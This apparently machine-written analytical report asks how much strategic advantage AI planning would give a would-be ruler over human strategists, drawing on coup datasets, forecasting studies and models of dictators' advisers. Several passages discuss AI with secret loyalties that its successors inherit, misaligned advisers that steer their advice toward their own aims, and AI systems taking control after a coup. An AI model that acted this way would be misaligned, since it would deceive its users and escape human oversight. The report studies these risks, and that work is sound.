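# How much strategic advantage AI advice gives a power grab over human strategists

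## The question and its terms

Anyone who seizes control of a state needs help planning the takeover and carrying it out. Until now that help has come from people such as officers, officials, party allies and lawyers. Capable AI systems could do some of the same work. A would-be ruler could plan with trusted people and use AI only to carry out the plan, or could hand over the planning too. Handing over the planning makes sense only if AI plans better than people do, and by enough to outweigh the risk that it is pursuing a different goal from the ruler's.

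The choice comes up in a small body of research on AI-enabled coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, that one person or a very small group could use advanced AI to take over a state, even an established democracy. They count strategic planning among the capabilities that would help, along with weapons development, persuasion and cyber offence. They leave open how much AI planning would add to what good human strategists already offer.

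### One president, two ways to plan

A fictional president is in the last term her constitution allows, but she means to stay in office. A constitutional court, a legislature and an electoral commission stand in her way. She trusts two people, her chief of staff and her lawyer. Her government also has an AI system that can do most of the desk work of a skilled official and discuss political strategy.

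In the human-planned arrangement, the president and her two confidants, the chief of staff and the lawyer, decide what to aim for, whom to bring in, and when and in what order to act. The AI system carries out tasks such as drafting a regulation, running a ministry's payroll or summarising reports. In the AI-planned arrangement, the AI system still does these tasks, but the president also describes her position to it, asks what she should do, and keeps asking as the court and the opposition respond. The confidants may still be present, but they no longer make the plan, and they may be unable to tell whether a puzzling piece of advice is very good or very bad.

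The two arrangements differ in the kind of work the AI does, not necessarily in how much AI the president uses. She could automate half her government and still plan with two human advisers. From here on, strategic planning means choosing aims, allies, timing and sequence against opponents who respond, where success becomes clear only at the end. Execution means carrying out set tasks within a plan, such as administration, surveillance, cyber operations or the use of force.

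The line between planning and execution is not sharp. Forecasting how the legislature will vote next week is a task, and the president will know within days whether the forecast was right. Advice on whether to hold the vote at all is part of the plan. Short-horizon AI is AI that people use only on tasks whose results they can judge soon and on their own merits. Much of execution consists of such tasks, but not all of it. For example, a ruler may not know whether a military robot will obey an unlawful order until someone gives one. Researchers disagree about whether a ruler who uses AI only for execution can avoid having to trust it.

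### Military coups and executive coups

A power grab is an illegitimate seizure of control over a state by one person or a small group. It takes two main forms. In a military coup, officers use or threaten force to replace the government, usually all at once. In an executive coup, which some writers call a self-coup or *autogolpe*, a head of state removes the checks on their own office, often over years and often through steps that each look lawful.

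The Forethought report's lead author, Tom Davidson, gives an example of each in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. His military case is Ghana, where officers took power but governed in a way that caused such widespread discontent that they eventually handed the country back to a more democratic government. His executive case is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades from the middle of the twentieth century. By 2020 most observers regarded it as authoritarian, though nobody can name the day it changed. The struggle went back and forth, and at one point, in Davidson's telling, opponents had the leader jailed before he came back to win re-election.

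Military coups have been common worldwide but rare in mature democracies. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, mostly in countries that mix democratic and autocratic institutions. Executive coups are the more likely danger for mature democracies, since leaders have gradually removed checks on their power in some fairly mature ones, including Hungary and Poland. The fictional president is attempting an executive coup. Her contest with the court and the legislature will run through many rounds, so if better planning helps in any kind of power grab, it plausibly helps in this one.

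### What would count as an advantage

The strategic edge is the rise in the chance of success from using AI planners instead of the best available human planners, all else equal. If the president would succeed three times in ten on a human plan and five times in ten on an AI plan, the edge is 20 percentage points. (These figures, like the others about her, are invented.) The comparison assumes that the AI is honestly trying to help her and leaves out the chance that it is not, which is counted separately. The available planners include anyone who would join her, so if her lawyer is a poor strategist and she could recruit a better one, she should not credit AI with an improvement that the better lawyer could have made. Many able strategists would refuse to take part in something illegal, and they do not count as available.

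A large edge is not always decisive. Suppose the president thinks failure means prison, and won't make the attempt unless her chance of success is at least 25%. An AI planner that raises her chance from 10% to 30% gives her a decisive edge, because it makes the attempt worth making. Raising her chance from 60% to 80% is also an edge of 20 points, but it doesn't change her decision, because she would have gone ahead anyway. An edge can also be decisive if she would lose by refusing AI advice, as she might if the opposition were planning with AI and she were not. The break-even edge lies between a small edge and a decisive one, at the point where the benefit of better planning equals the added risk of relying on an AI planner.

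Nobody has measured how much strategic advantage AI advice would give a power grab, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. For most of what AI might do, they can argue from the number and speed of its copies. They estimate that a leading company could run millions or even billions of copies by 2030 if AI came to need no more computation than the human brain. A copy that thought ten times as fast as a person, around the clock, would do about a month of human thinking in a day. This argument is strong for weapons research, where more researchers get more research done, but weaker for politics, where a president with a million more strategists would still have to wait for a court to rule. They write in their appendix that it is unclear how much of an advantage AI will have over humans in campaigning, deal-making and strategy, because extra people add less in those fields than in technology.

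### Alignment, and advisers with other aims

In the AXRP interview, Filan describes alignment as getting an AI to do what a person wants. In this report, the word means the degree to which an AI system pursues what its user intends. Alignment in this sense does not guarantee good conduct, since a perfectly aligned AI system used by the fictional president would help her stay in office illegally.

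A misaligned adviser is an AI planner whose aims differ from the user's and which may shape its advice to serve its own. The term does not cover AI systems that openly refuse to help with a power grab, which Davidson and colleagues want developers to build. A president who meets such a refusal knows she has no AI planner, but a misaligned adviser gives her a plan that may serve aims other than hers without her knowing.

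### Three risk factors, and where advice belongs

In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues traced the danger of AI-enabled coups to three risk factors, all of which require AI far more capable than the systems of that time.

The first is singular loyalty, where builders openly design AI systems to obey one person or office. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order, leak it or go on strike. A ruler who could replace those people with obedient machines would no longer face that constraint. In one of the report's examples, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let the deployment proceed.

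Secret loyalty is harder to see, because the AI systems appear to serve the law or the public while actually serving one actor. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. That person could have AI systems build the hidden loyalty into their successors, including the ones the armed forces eventually buy. A system given a secret loyalty on purpose would behave much like one that had picked up hidden aims by accident in training. The fictional president therefore has reason to worry, because an adviser secretly loyal to the company that made it is misaligned from her point of view.

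Exclusive access means that a few people have AI capabilities that their opponents lack. Davidson and colleagues expect access to the most capable systems to narrow in two ways. Fewer organisations will be able to build them, because costs are rising, AI that speeds up AI research could put one developer far ahead, and governments may merge projects for security. Inside each organisation, fewer people may be allowed to use them without restriction, while executives and heads of state demand access for themselves. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them.

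Strategic advice belongs mainly under exclusive access, because its value depends on what the other side has. A president's plan against a court becomes much less effective if the court's defenders can ask an equally good AI what she is likely to do next, whereas a system that obeys her is useful to her whether or not the opposition has one like it. Filan suggested roughly this division to Davidson in the AXRP interview, saying that outwitting opponents depends more on exclusive access and filling the state with obedient AI depends more on singular loyalty, and Davidson agreed. The categories overlap, since a head of state could ask an AI adviser how to win acceptance for singularly loyal military systems, and secretly loyal AI could give bad advice to that leader's opponents.

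Davidson also told AXRP that he thinks loyal AI systems could be enough without exclusive access. A head of state who got the armed forces to adopt AI systems that answered only to the presidency might not need a brilliant adviser, he said, because "the strategy was just quite obvious". He was much less sure that exclusive access would be enough without loyal systems in the army or the civil service, and he thought its most natural use would be to get such systems adopted. This is one researcher's judgement about an imagined case, and it assumes a robot army that no country has. Still, it counts against the idea that a power grab requires superhuman planning, at least for someone who starts with the powers of a president.

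In the report's own story of an executive coup, a head of state gains sole use of a vast AI workforce and wins. The workforce handles political strategy, but also messaging, surveillance, lawsuits and a cyber attack. The story does not settle the point because Davidson and colleagues do not separate how much the plan contributed to his win from how much the other labour did, and a president with human planners could also have had that labour.

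### Why the answer changes estimates of risk

If nobody could carry out a power grab without AI planning, untrustworthy AI would protect a state against human usurpers in one of two ways. A president might decide not to try because she knew that her AI adviser could be working against her. Or she might be unaware of the risk, follow the AI's advice, and find that it had taken the power she wanted. Davidson and colleagues describe the second outcome, in which a coup carried out with deceptively misaligned AI might succeed for a time before the AI systems took over. The human-led power grab would then have failed, but the country would be under the AI's control.

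If human planning is good enough, the protection is weaker. The president can keep AI away from the plan, and her doubts about its aims need not stop her. Suppose an analyst puts at 40% the chance that the best AI planners will be untrustworthy and that would-be rulers will know it. If every workable power grab requires an AI planner, the analyst should cut the estimated risk of human-led power grabs by 40%. If half of them could go ahead on human plans, the cut is only 20%, and if all of them could, this argument gives no reason for a cut at all. (AI too unreliable even for execution would still get in a usurper's way.)

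Filan and Davidson disagreed in their AXRP interview about how strongly doubts about an AI system would deter someone from using it in a coup. Filan suggested that a company head with a comfortable life would be unlikely to stage a coup with a system that had a one-in-twenty chance of having its own agenda. Davidson argued that a company that had released the system to the public would already have accepted that risk, and that making the system loyal to its boss would not necessarily increase it. Filan answered that a coup would also mean deploying the AI more widely and quickly than the company had otherwise intended. Davidson agreed that this could make a company hesitate if it was worried about misalignment, but he expects many companies not to worry much.

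The disagreement is about how much risk the plot adds to what the plotter already faced. For the fictional president, it adds a lot if she needs AI to plan. She may be used to letting an AI system handle payroll, but asking it how to stay out of prison takes much more trust.

Whether she should ask depends on the strategic edge and the risk of betrayal. The strategic edge is the difference between her chance of success with AI planners who serve her faithfully and her chance with human planners. She has to weigh it against the difference between the risk that the AI betrays her and the risk that her human planners do. Her chief of staff might go to the press, make a deal with the opposition or want the presidency for himself. The AI system might have aims that nobody intended, or a loyalty that its maker planted. Somebody might also tamper with it. In Davidson and colleagues' scenario of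 a military coup, officers hack an AI system that most of the armed forces rely on for advice. Since she is comparing the two risks, an AI adviser that is far from trustworthy could still be the safer choice for a president surrounded by rivals.

The last factor is who else has the same advice. If the opposition, the court's allies and the press can all consult an AI planner as good as hers, they can use it to anticipate her moves, and she may lose much of the advantage she hoped for. She might then need AI advice just to keep up with them, and would risk betrayal without improving her original position.

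## What human planners contribute and the risks they bring

How much AI planners would add depends on how good human planners already are and how much planning affects the outcome. Having the right people in place may matter more than the quality of the plan. Most of the evidence comes from military coups, which happen quickly and are fairly easy to count. It applies less directly to an executive coup like the fictional president's.

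### Why officers join a coup

In *Seizing Power* (2017), the political scientist Singh describes a coup as a coordination game, rather than a battle won by the side with more military power or an election won by the side with more public support. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, he defines a coordination game as a situation in which each person has an incentive to do what the others are doing, and so chooses by guessing what they will do. Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and on data he assembled about 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000.

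Suppose that ten commanders care only about ending up on the winning side, and that a coup succeeds if at least six of them join. Each commander's best choice is to do what they expect the others to do, so the coup succeeds if they all expect the others to join and fails if they all expect the others to stay out. Only their expectations differ between the two cases, while their troops, weapons and political opinions are the same.

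Most of the officers Singh interviewed told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they backed in a coup, according to a review in War on the Rocks. Their own interests and their responsibility for their soldiers pushed them towards the likely winner. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that people caught up in a coup have trouble telling whether it will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look inevitable.

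A good strategist could help with this, since the problem is to predict what each commander believes about the others. But those beliefs also depend on who is leading the coup. Singh sorts coups by whether the plotters come from the top, the middle or the bottom of the armed forces, and finds that each type has a different chance of success. Australian Outlook's review of the book notes a high correlation between the plotters' rank and success. Later research also finds that coups by top officers are much more likely to succeed than coups by middle and lower ranks. One reason is that when a chief of staff announces that the army has changed the government, each of the ten commanders knows that the others will probably believe it, while they would have less reason to believe a captain.

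In the working paper *When Coups Win*, the economist Capozza reaches a similar view with a formal model. In his model, plotters' influence comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and adding more people to the plot contributes nothing. He also reports that the actors with the least firepower succeed most often, which is hard to explain if coups are battles.

Human planners can bring rank and a following as well as advice. If the president's chief of staff has the confidence of the interior ministry, his presence in the plot changes what other officials expect. An AI planner has no rank or following of its own. Measuring the strategic edge with all else equal means assuming that the president keeps the chief of staff's support when she stops following his advice. In practice, he might resent being replaced and withdraw it.

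### How often attempts succeed

About half of all coup attempts succeed. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) presents a dataset that many researchers use, and its codebook defines a coup as an overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting head of state by unconstitutional means. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. One later tally of coups since 1950 lists 491 attempts, of which 245 succeeded. In a separate dataset that begins in 1946, about half of the attempts failed.

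Under the seven-day rule, these figures measure whether plotters can take power and are little evidence of whether they can keep it. Ghana's officers would count as successful even though they eventually gave power back. A planner who was excellent in the first week and hopeless afterwards would have a high success rate in the data.

Nor does the 50% success rate mean that a better planner could add up to 50 percentage points. Capozza argues that the rate mostly reflects when plotters decide to act. Suppose that a plotter would gain G from success and lose L from failure. An attempt is worth making if the chance of success, p, satisfies

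p × G > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L / (G + L).

If the gain from success equals the loss from failure, a plotter needs at least a 50% chance of success to act. The fictional president, who would act at 25%, must value success three times as much as she fears failure. Plotters who act as soon as their chances reach their threshold will succeed at a rate close to it, however well they plan. Better planning would let more plots reach the threshold, which would increase the number of attempts but might hardly change the success rate.

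Some of the evidence fits this model imperfectly. Capozza says that the success rate barely changes even as attempts become much rarer, but in 2017 the Pew Research Center, using a different count, reported that the rate had fallen over time. Rates also vary between countries, from 7 successes in 20 attempts in Argentina to 9 in 13 in Haiti, although the numbers are too small to show much. Capozza's main point doesn't depend on a constant rate, though. As long as plotters wait for good odds, the attempts in the data are a selected group, so their success rate is a poor guide to what planning contributes.

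The link between rank and success leaves open how much planning matters once position is taken into account. Suppose, using invented rates, that coups by top officers succeed 70% of the time, coups by middle ranks 50% and coups by junior ranks 30%, with equally many of each. Rank would then account for only about 11% of the variance in outcomes. The other 89% would include any effect of the plotters' planning, along with luck, the defenders' plans and everything else that rank doesn't capture. The main coup datasets do not grade the quality of plans, so nobody can say how much of the variation that rank leaves unexplained is due to planning.

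In the same example, a junior officer's plot would need a strategic edge of 40 percentage points to match the chances of one led by the top command. For someone already in a strong position, a good plan might add much less and still be worth having.

The success rate of power grabs by incumbents is less well established than that of coups. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, combined eight major datasets with his own research and verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. He found significant discrepancies among the existing sources, partly because they define self-coups differently. He counts only rapid, illegal power grabs by sitting leaders, so the fictional president's attempt would not appear in his database if she spread it over several years. Gradual takeovers are also harder to classify as successes or failures, because they may have no clear beginning and a leader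 who gives up early may never seem to have tried.

Still, an incumbent already has much of what Singh and Capozza consider important. She commands people, holds a central position in the state, and can make others expect her to win. Leaders who come to power in a coup are far more likely to be removed later than incumbents who extend their own rule. This fits Davidson's guess that a head of state with a loyal robot army would not need a brilliant strategy. But a gradual attempt involves many rounds, each requiring judgement.

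### How well political experts predict

A plan relies on predictions about what other people will do, so one way to assess human planners is to ask how well experts predict politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test, which Collins reviews in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. For almost 20 years, Tetlock asked a range of experts to forecast events, then compared their forecasts with what happened.

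The experts did poorly. CNNMoney's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reports that the best of them could explain no more than 20% of the variability in outcomes. Crude algorithms that simply extended past trends explained 25% to 30%, and sophisticated ones explained 47%. An essay in Cato Unbound describes the average expert as slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than an algorithm that always predicted more of the same. (CNNMoney counts 82,361 forecasts and Cato Unbound about 28,000 predictions, probably because one prediction could involve several probabilities.)

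Political expertise has some value, although these results are often taken to mean that it is worthless. Tetlock found that experts who drew on many ideas, whom he called foxes, did clearly better than those who relied on one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) also rejects the claim that the experts were no better than dart-throwing chimps, but accepts that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields. The specialists also had trouble beating simple extrapolation on leader turnover and policy changes, which are close to the questions a would-be ruler would ask.

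The same paper tests some of the longest forecasts in the project. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated how likely certain countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast whether national borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers in 2022 with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 90% to an event that happens scores 0.01, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

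On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. The specialists' advantage was mainly in distinguishing more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference too small to be meaningful. Errors grew about 2.5 times faster with time on the border questions than on the nuclear ones. Both groups still beat a border forecast based on the actual rate of border changes, which nobody could have known in advance.

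The samples were tiny, with 13 forecasters in 1988 (4 of them nuclear specialists) and 34 in 1997 (11 nuclear specialists and 9 border specialists). Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance. A court's response to an unlawful decree is much faster and less settled. Still, the study suggests that expertise can help a lot on one political question and not at all on another. A nuclear programme needs facilities and materials that specialists can watch for. Secessions and border disputes depend more on what rival groups decide, so they are arguably the better comparison for a power grab.

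Persuasion is another part of political strategy, and experiments can test practitioners' judgement of it. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 messages about 21 political issues in a large survey experiment. They asked political practitioners and members of the public to predict which messages had worked best, and both groups did barely better than chance. The practitioners had a more realistic idea of how small the average effect would be, but they were not meaningfully better than the public once the researchers allowed for that. More experienced practitioners did no better than less experienced ones.

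Expertise helped more in another study, *Politicizing mask-wearing*, which asked 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople to forecast how seven messages would affect Republicans' and Democrats' attitudes to masks and their use of them. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, although all three groups overestimated the effects. Broockman and colleagues' result deserves more weight for politics in general, because it covers 172 messages about 21 issues rather than seven about one health measure.

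None of these studies tests planning. A planner has to find a way to make a court more likely to back down, not just predict whether it will. A mediocre forecaster could still be a superb negotiator, and the president's confidants may know the judges personally, unlike general experts. Forecasting scores are evidence about only one part of strategy, though an important one if Singh is right that coups depend on guessing what others will do.

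### Room for improvement, or an unpredictable field

How much of a strategic edge a better adviser could provide depends on why human forecasts are poor. If people use the available evidence badly, the adviser could do much more with it, but if the evidence doesn't determine the outcome, nobody could do much better.

The first explanation is at least partly true, because Tetlock's algorithms beat the experts without any inside knowledge. The experts must therefore have been missing or misusing information. In a class for Edge (2015), Tetlock also described forecasting tournaments in which teamwork, prediction markets and short training in common biases all improved people's accuracy, and giving more weight to forecasters with good records improved it further. The best human baseline for an AI system is therefore a trained team with a known record, which is harder to beat than the average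 expert.

But a plot can't easily use such a team. These methods work by recruiting many people, asking them many questions and keeping the ones who turn out to be right. A conspiracy has to stay small because every additional person might expose it. The president has to rely on people she already trusts, and she probably doesn't know their forecasting records. Her human planners may be well below the best that people can do, which would increase the strategic edge from AI advice.

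The second explanation has support too. Even Tetlock's most sophisticated algorithms left more than half of the variability unexplained. The algorithms also worked by extending past patterns, which works better for government spending than for a confrontation that has never happened. Their lead over the experts therefore shows less room to improve on human judgment in a power grab than in economic forecasting.

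Research on political advertising suggests how both explanations can be true. Hewitt, Broockman, Coppock and other researchers analysed a complete archive of experiments that campaigns had run on their own advertisements. The advertisements differed in persuasiveness by amounts that were small but large enough to matter. Common theories of persuasion did not reliably predict which ones would work, and cleverer theorising might not have done so either, but campaigns could find out by testing them.

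Human weakness of this kind leaves a lot of room for improvement where a planner can test an idea and see the result. The president could learn within weeks which of two speeches people prefer, but she can't run a trial confrontation with the constitutional court, see who backs down, and start again. Where such feedback is missing, experts' poor record shows that the problem is hard and gives little reason to expect a more intelligent adviser to solve it.

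### Why able advisers are harder to trust

The president needs both skill and loyalty from her confidants, and the two can conflict. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2011) explain why in *Dictators and Their Viziers*. In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach credits them with the first formal model of this trade-off in autocracies.

In the model, a ruler appoints a close adviser, the vizier. An outside rival, either strong or weak, may then try to overthrow the ruler and offer the vizier a reward for joining in. The vizier profits by joining a strong rival but is likely to be caught and punished after joining a weak one. A more competent vizier is better at telling the two apart.

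A simplified example shows why that makes him dangerous. Suppose that one rival in four is strong enough to win if the vizier helps, and that the rest always lose. The vizier would gain as much from a successful betrayal as he would lose from a failed one, so he switches sides only if he thinks the rival is more likely than not to win. A vizier who can't judge rivals gives every one of them a 25% chance of winning, so he always stays loyal.

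Now suppose the vizier judges each rival correctly 70% of the time. Weak rivals are common, and he mistakes some of them for strong ones. When he thinks a rival is strong, he is right only 44% of the time, so he still stays loyal. A vizier who judges correctly 90% of the time is right 75% of the time when he thinks a rival is strong, so he joins that rival. The ruler then loses power in 22.5% of all cases.

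More generally, let p be the share of rivals who are strong and a the vizier's accuracy. When he judges a rival to be strong, the probability that he is right is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)).

This exceeds one-half when a exceeds 1 − p. If one rival in four is strong, the ruler can safely employ a vizier who is up to 75% accurate. For a more vulnerable ruler, with 40% of rivals strong, the limit is 60%. In their fuller model, Egorov and Sonin also find that rulers choose mediocre but loyal advisers over able ones, especially when the rulers are weak.

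The fictional president faces this problem with her lawyer. She values him because he can judge whether the constitutional court is likely to give way. The same judgment lets him see when she is about to lose and when he would do better by going to the prosecutors. A lawyer without it will be safer for her but will give worse advice.

One of the paper's authors called its approach a "toy model" in The Moscow Times (*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, 2013), explaining that such models give a rough idea of how something works but are often impractical for precise estimates and forecasts. The trade-off also depends on the adviser's motives. In the model he acts only on reward and punishment, but friendship or conviction might keep a real chief of staff in place even when he knows the president is going to lose. Convictions can also work against the president, since an adviser may refuse to commit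 a profitable crime.

Other models reach a similar trade-off between loyalty and competence in different ways. In Zakharov (2016), *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, the subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and his choice determines the dictator's chance of survival. Able subordinates have less reason to protect the current ruler, because the next one will probably want them too.

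Gehlbach describes a model he is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the adviser himself may seize power. The ruler can choose to have no close adviser, as Idi Amin did in Uganda, and is more likely to do so if he is incompetent or if power is so profitable that any adviser would be tempted to take it. Most rulers in the model choose someone of middling ability. Gehlbach's example is Stalin's deputy Vyacheslav Molotov, who was capable but no match for Trotsky as a strategist. Only very able rulers can risk having very able advisers. Kemal Atatürk could rely on İsmet İnönü for most of his 15 years in power, but Gehlbach considers such partnerships exceptional.

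If these models are roughly right, the people who most need help with planning get the worst help from human strategists. AI planners would add relatively little for a strong and capable leader, who can already attract good strategists and control them. They could add much more for a weak or incompetent leader, who has poor advisers or none. AI may therefore give the largest strategic advantage to plotters whose chances are otherwise low. Some of them would still fail, because even an excellent plan can't make up for a lack of support. For others, better planning might make an attempt worthwhile.

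### Plots that insiders stopped

Human confidants can ruin a plot by exposing it or refusing to take part, so organisers take a risk each time they approach someone. In 1934 Smedley Butler, a retired US general, told a congressional committee that a bond salesman had tried to recruit him to lead a march of veterans to take over the government. Historians still disagree about how serious the plan was.

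In a more recent example, Brazil's incumbent president, Jair Bolsonaro, lost the election of October 2022 and then talked to the heads of the armed forces about ways to stay in power. The commanders of the army and the air force later testified that they had refused to support him. His aide-de-camp, Mauro Cid, made a plea deal and gave evidence against him. In September 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro of attempting a coup.

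The commanders and the aide, Cid, caused Bolsonaro different kinds of trouble. Bolsonaro needed the commanders to carry out any plan, and even a brilliant AI planner would not have changed that. Cid learned incriminating things by working closely with him. A would-be ruler who planned with AI might need fewer aides like Cid, but would still depend on commanders as long as humans controlled the armed forces.

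The risk of exposure also accumulates. Tetlock and colleagues give the standard formula, 1 − (1 − f)^T, for the chance that an event happens at least once in T independent periods if its probability in each period is f. If there is a 2% chance each month that one of the president's confidants talks, the chance that it happens within three years is 52%. People tend to underestimate how quickly such risks add up, so the president may trust her confidants more than she should. But the steps in a gradual takeover often look lawful, and a confidant who went to the press in the first year might have little to reveal.

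No one knows the real monthly figure, or how often human confidants betray or refuse would-be rulers. Powell and Thyne count only overt attempts, so their data leave out a plot that ends when a general says no in private. Some coup datasets, such as the one from the Cline Center at the University of Illinois, also include conspiracies, but only those that somebody discovered. It is also difficult to decide what counts as a conspiracy, and the centre once withdrew a version of its data files because it had wrongly labelled a single event as one.

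Plots missing from the record could bias an estimate of confidants' reliability in either direction. Confidants look more cooperative than they are when quiet refusals go unrecorded, and less trustworthy than they are when the record omits plots that faded away while everyone stayed loyal. Famous betrayals are remembered partly because they became public, so a list of them can't show how often confidants betray plots.

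The gap matters because AI planning might have its greatest effect there. Suppose that of 100 plots, 40 end when someone refuses, 20 are exposed, and 40 go ahead. If half of those 40 succeed, the coup data will show a success rate of 50%, although only 20 of the 100 plots led to power. If planning with AI halves the losses from refusal and exposure, because fewer people need to know, then 70 plots go ahead and 35 succeed. The recorded success rate is still 50%, but the number of successful power grabs has risen by three-quarters. This gain would come from involving fewer people, so it belongs in the comparison of betrayal risks and not in the strategic edge. It would also be much smaller if most refusals came from people like the Brazilian commanders, whom the plotters needed no matter how they planned.

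## How unpredictability limits the value of better strategy

Political experts forecast badly, possibly because nobody could forecast much better. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman built a general argument on that possibility in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They expect AI to outdo people in work such as software engineering and hacking, but to have a much smaller advantage, if any, in long-term strategy. If they are right, the fictional president would gain little by replacing competent human planners with AI.

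Barak and Edelman asked whether AI systems with long-term goals of their own could take control from humanity, and set aside the ways people might use AI against each other. But their central comparison is close to the president's choice. They compare AI that makes long-term plans with humans who make their own plans and use short-term AI for the rest. They argue that an AI takeover could happen only if countries and companies that restricted themselves to short-term AI would fall badly behind. If they would not, a plotter who kept AI out of the planning might not fall behind either.

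### Why better reasoning may pay less over long horizons

The argument starts from the premise that nobody can test a strategy for a company or a country in advance, the way engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, even though the bridge has to stand for decades. Instead, a strategist has to predict where the strategy will lead.

Predictions get worse the further ahead they reach, until they are no better than a simple rule of thumb. A detailed computer model of the atmosphere easily beats the average for the time of year at predicting tomorrow's weather, but for a day two months away the average is about as good as anything. Forecasting as well as possible takes more and more skill as the forecast reaches further ahead, up to the point where the rule of thumb does just as well. Beyond that point, the most capable forecaster does no better than someone who knows the rule,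 which takes only limited skill to use.

More intelligence can't extend forecasts very far in a chaotic system, where small errors in measuring the present quickly become large errors about the future. In pinball, for example, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the disks on the table, according to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*. An error of a hundredth of a millimetre therefore grows to about three centimetres after five hits. Measuring the starting position a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by only eight or nine hits.

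Barak and Edelman think that large social systems reach this limit too, because they contain many people who are each hard to predict. They claim only that outcomes depend heavily on small differences at the start, not that societies meet the formal definition of chaos. A coup can depend on such differences. Suppose that the first of ten commanders will join whatever happens, the second will join once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on. All ten will join. But if the second commander waits for two others instead of one, only the first will join. An adviser who was slightly wrong about the second commander and right about the other nine would expect all ten to join, when only one would.

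Individual people may also be unpredictable in ways no adviser could overcome. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page from a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that networks of neurons can behave chaotically, typically becoming unpredictable in less than a second. If a judge's decision depends on such processes, even a perfect copy of the judge's brain would soon diverge from the original. The best way to predict the decision might then be to imagine being in the judge's position, as the judge's friends already do. But AI Impacts accepts that people are often predictable anyway, so its argument gives a reason to expect some limit on prediction but doesn't show where that limit lies.

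Barak and Edelman therefore conclude that superior reasoning is most valuable over intermediate time horizons, where prediction is difficult but still possible. They quote Tetlock's advice to forecasters to skip questions that simple rules can answer and questions that no method can answer, and to work on the ones in between. Tetlock's specialists had trouble beating simple extrapolation, which fits the argument fairly well but does not show whether a forecaster much better than any human would have had the same trouble.

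Barak and Edelman also doubt that AI can easily learn long-term strategy. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns from the rewards they bring. If the reward comes only after many steps, and any step might lead to a dead end, the system rarely reaches a reward it can learn from. With a 5% chance of a dead end at each step, about 60% of attempts survive ten steps, but only 0.6% survive a hundred. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, could return to the same position and try different moves, but nobody can do that with a constitutional crisis.

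This part of the argument has held up less well. Reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings when Barak and Edelman wrote, but AI companies now use it routinely. A reader on the forum LessWrong also noted that language models trained only to predict the next word still learn a good deal about how events unfold over long periods, and that humans are bad at long-horizon tasks too, so AI might not be at a disadvantage. But if politics is unpredictable, better training will not make it predictable.

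### The Swedish test scores

To show that long-term decisions depend less on reasoning, Barak and Edelman compare the cognitive test scores of Swedish men in different occupations. The scores come from army entrance exams, in a dataset that Dal Bó and colleagues assembled.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
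| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

Politicians and chief executives make decisions that have longer horizons or involve more people, yet they scored lower than doctors. They also earned more. Members of parliament averaged 802,000 kronor a year and doctors 640,000, so low pay can't explain why the highest scorers didn't go into politics. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the mean. They treat this skill as AI's main advantage over people, and infer that it would help an AI leader much less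 than an AI engineer.

But selection on several traits could produce the same scores even if better reasoning helped leaders at every level. A LessWrong reader made this objection, and AI Impacts makes a similar one, using charisma as an example. Suppose that success as a leader depends equally on four unrelated traits, including reasoning, and that the best person in every thousand gets the job. The average leader would be only about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean in reasoning. With 16 such traits, the average would fall to about 0.84, almost exactly the figure for chief executives of large firms.

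The scores therefore don't show that the returns to reasoning diminish, though they do suggest that reasoning is a modest part of what gets people to the top. AI could still have a large advantage, because its lead in reasoning might be far greater than the difference between any two people. Barak replied in the comments that he couldn't rule this out but saw no evidence for it. He could imagine an AI ten times better than himself at proving theorems, but he wasn't sure it would be ten times better than Joe Biden at being president.

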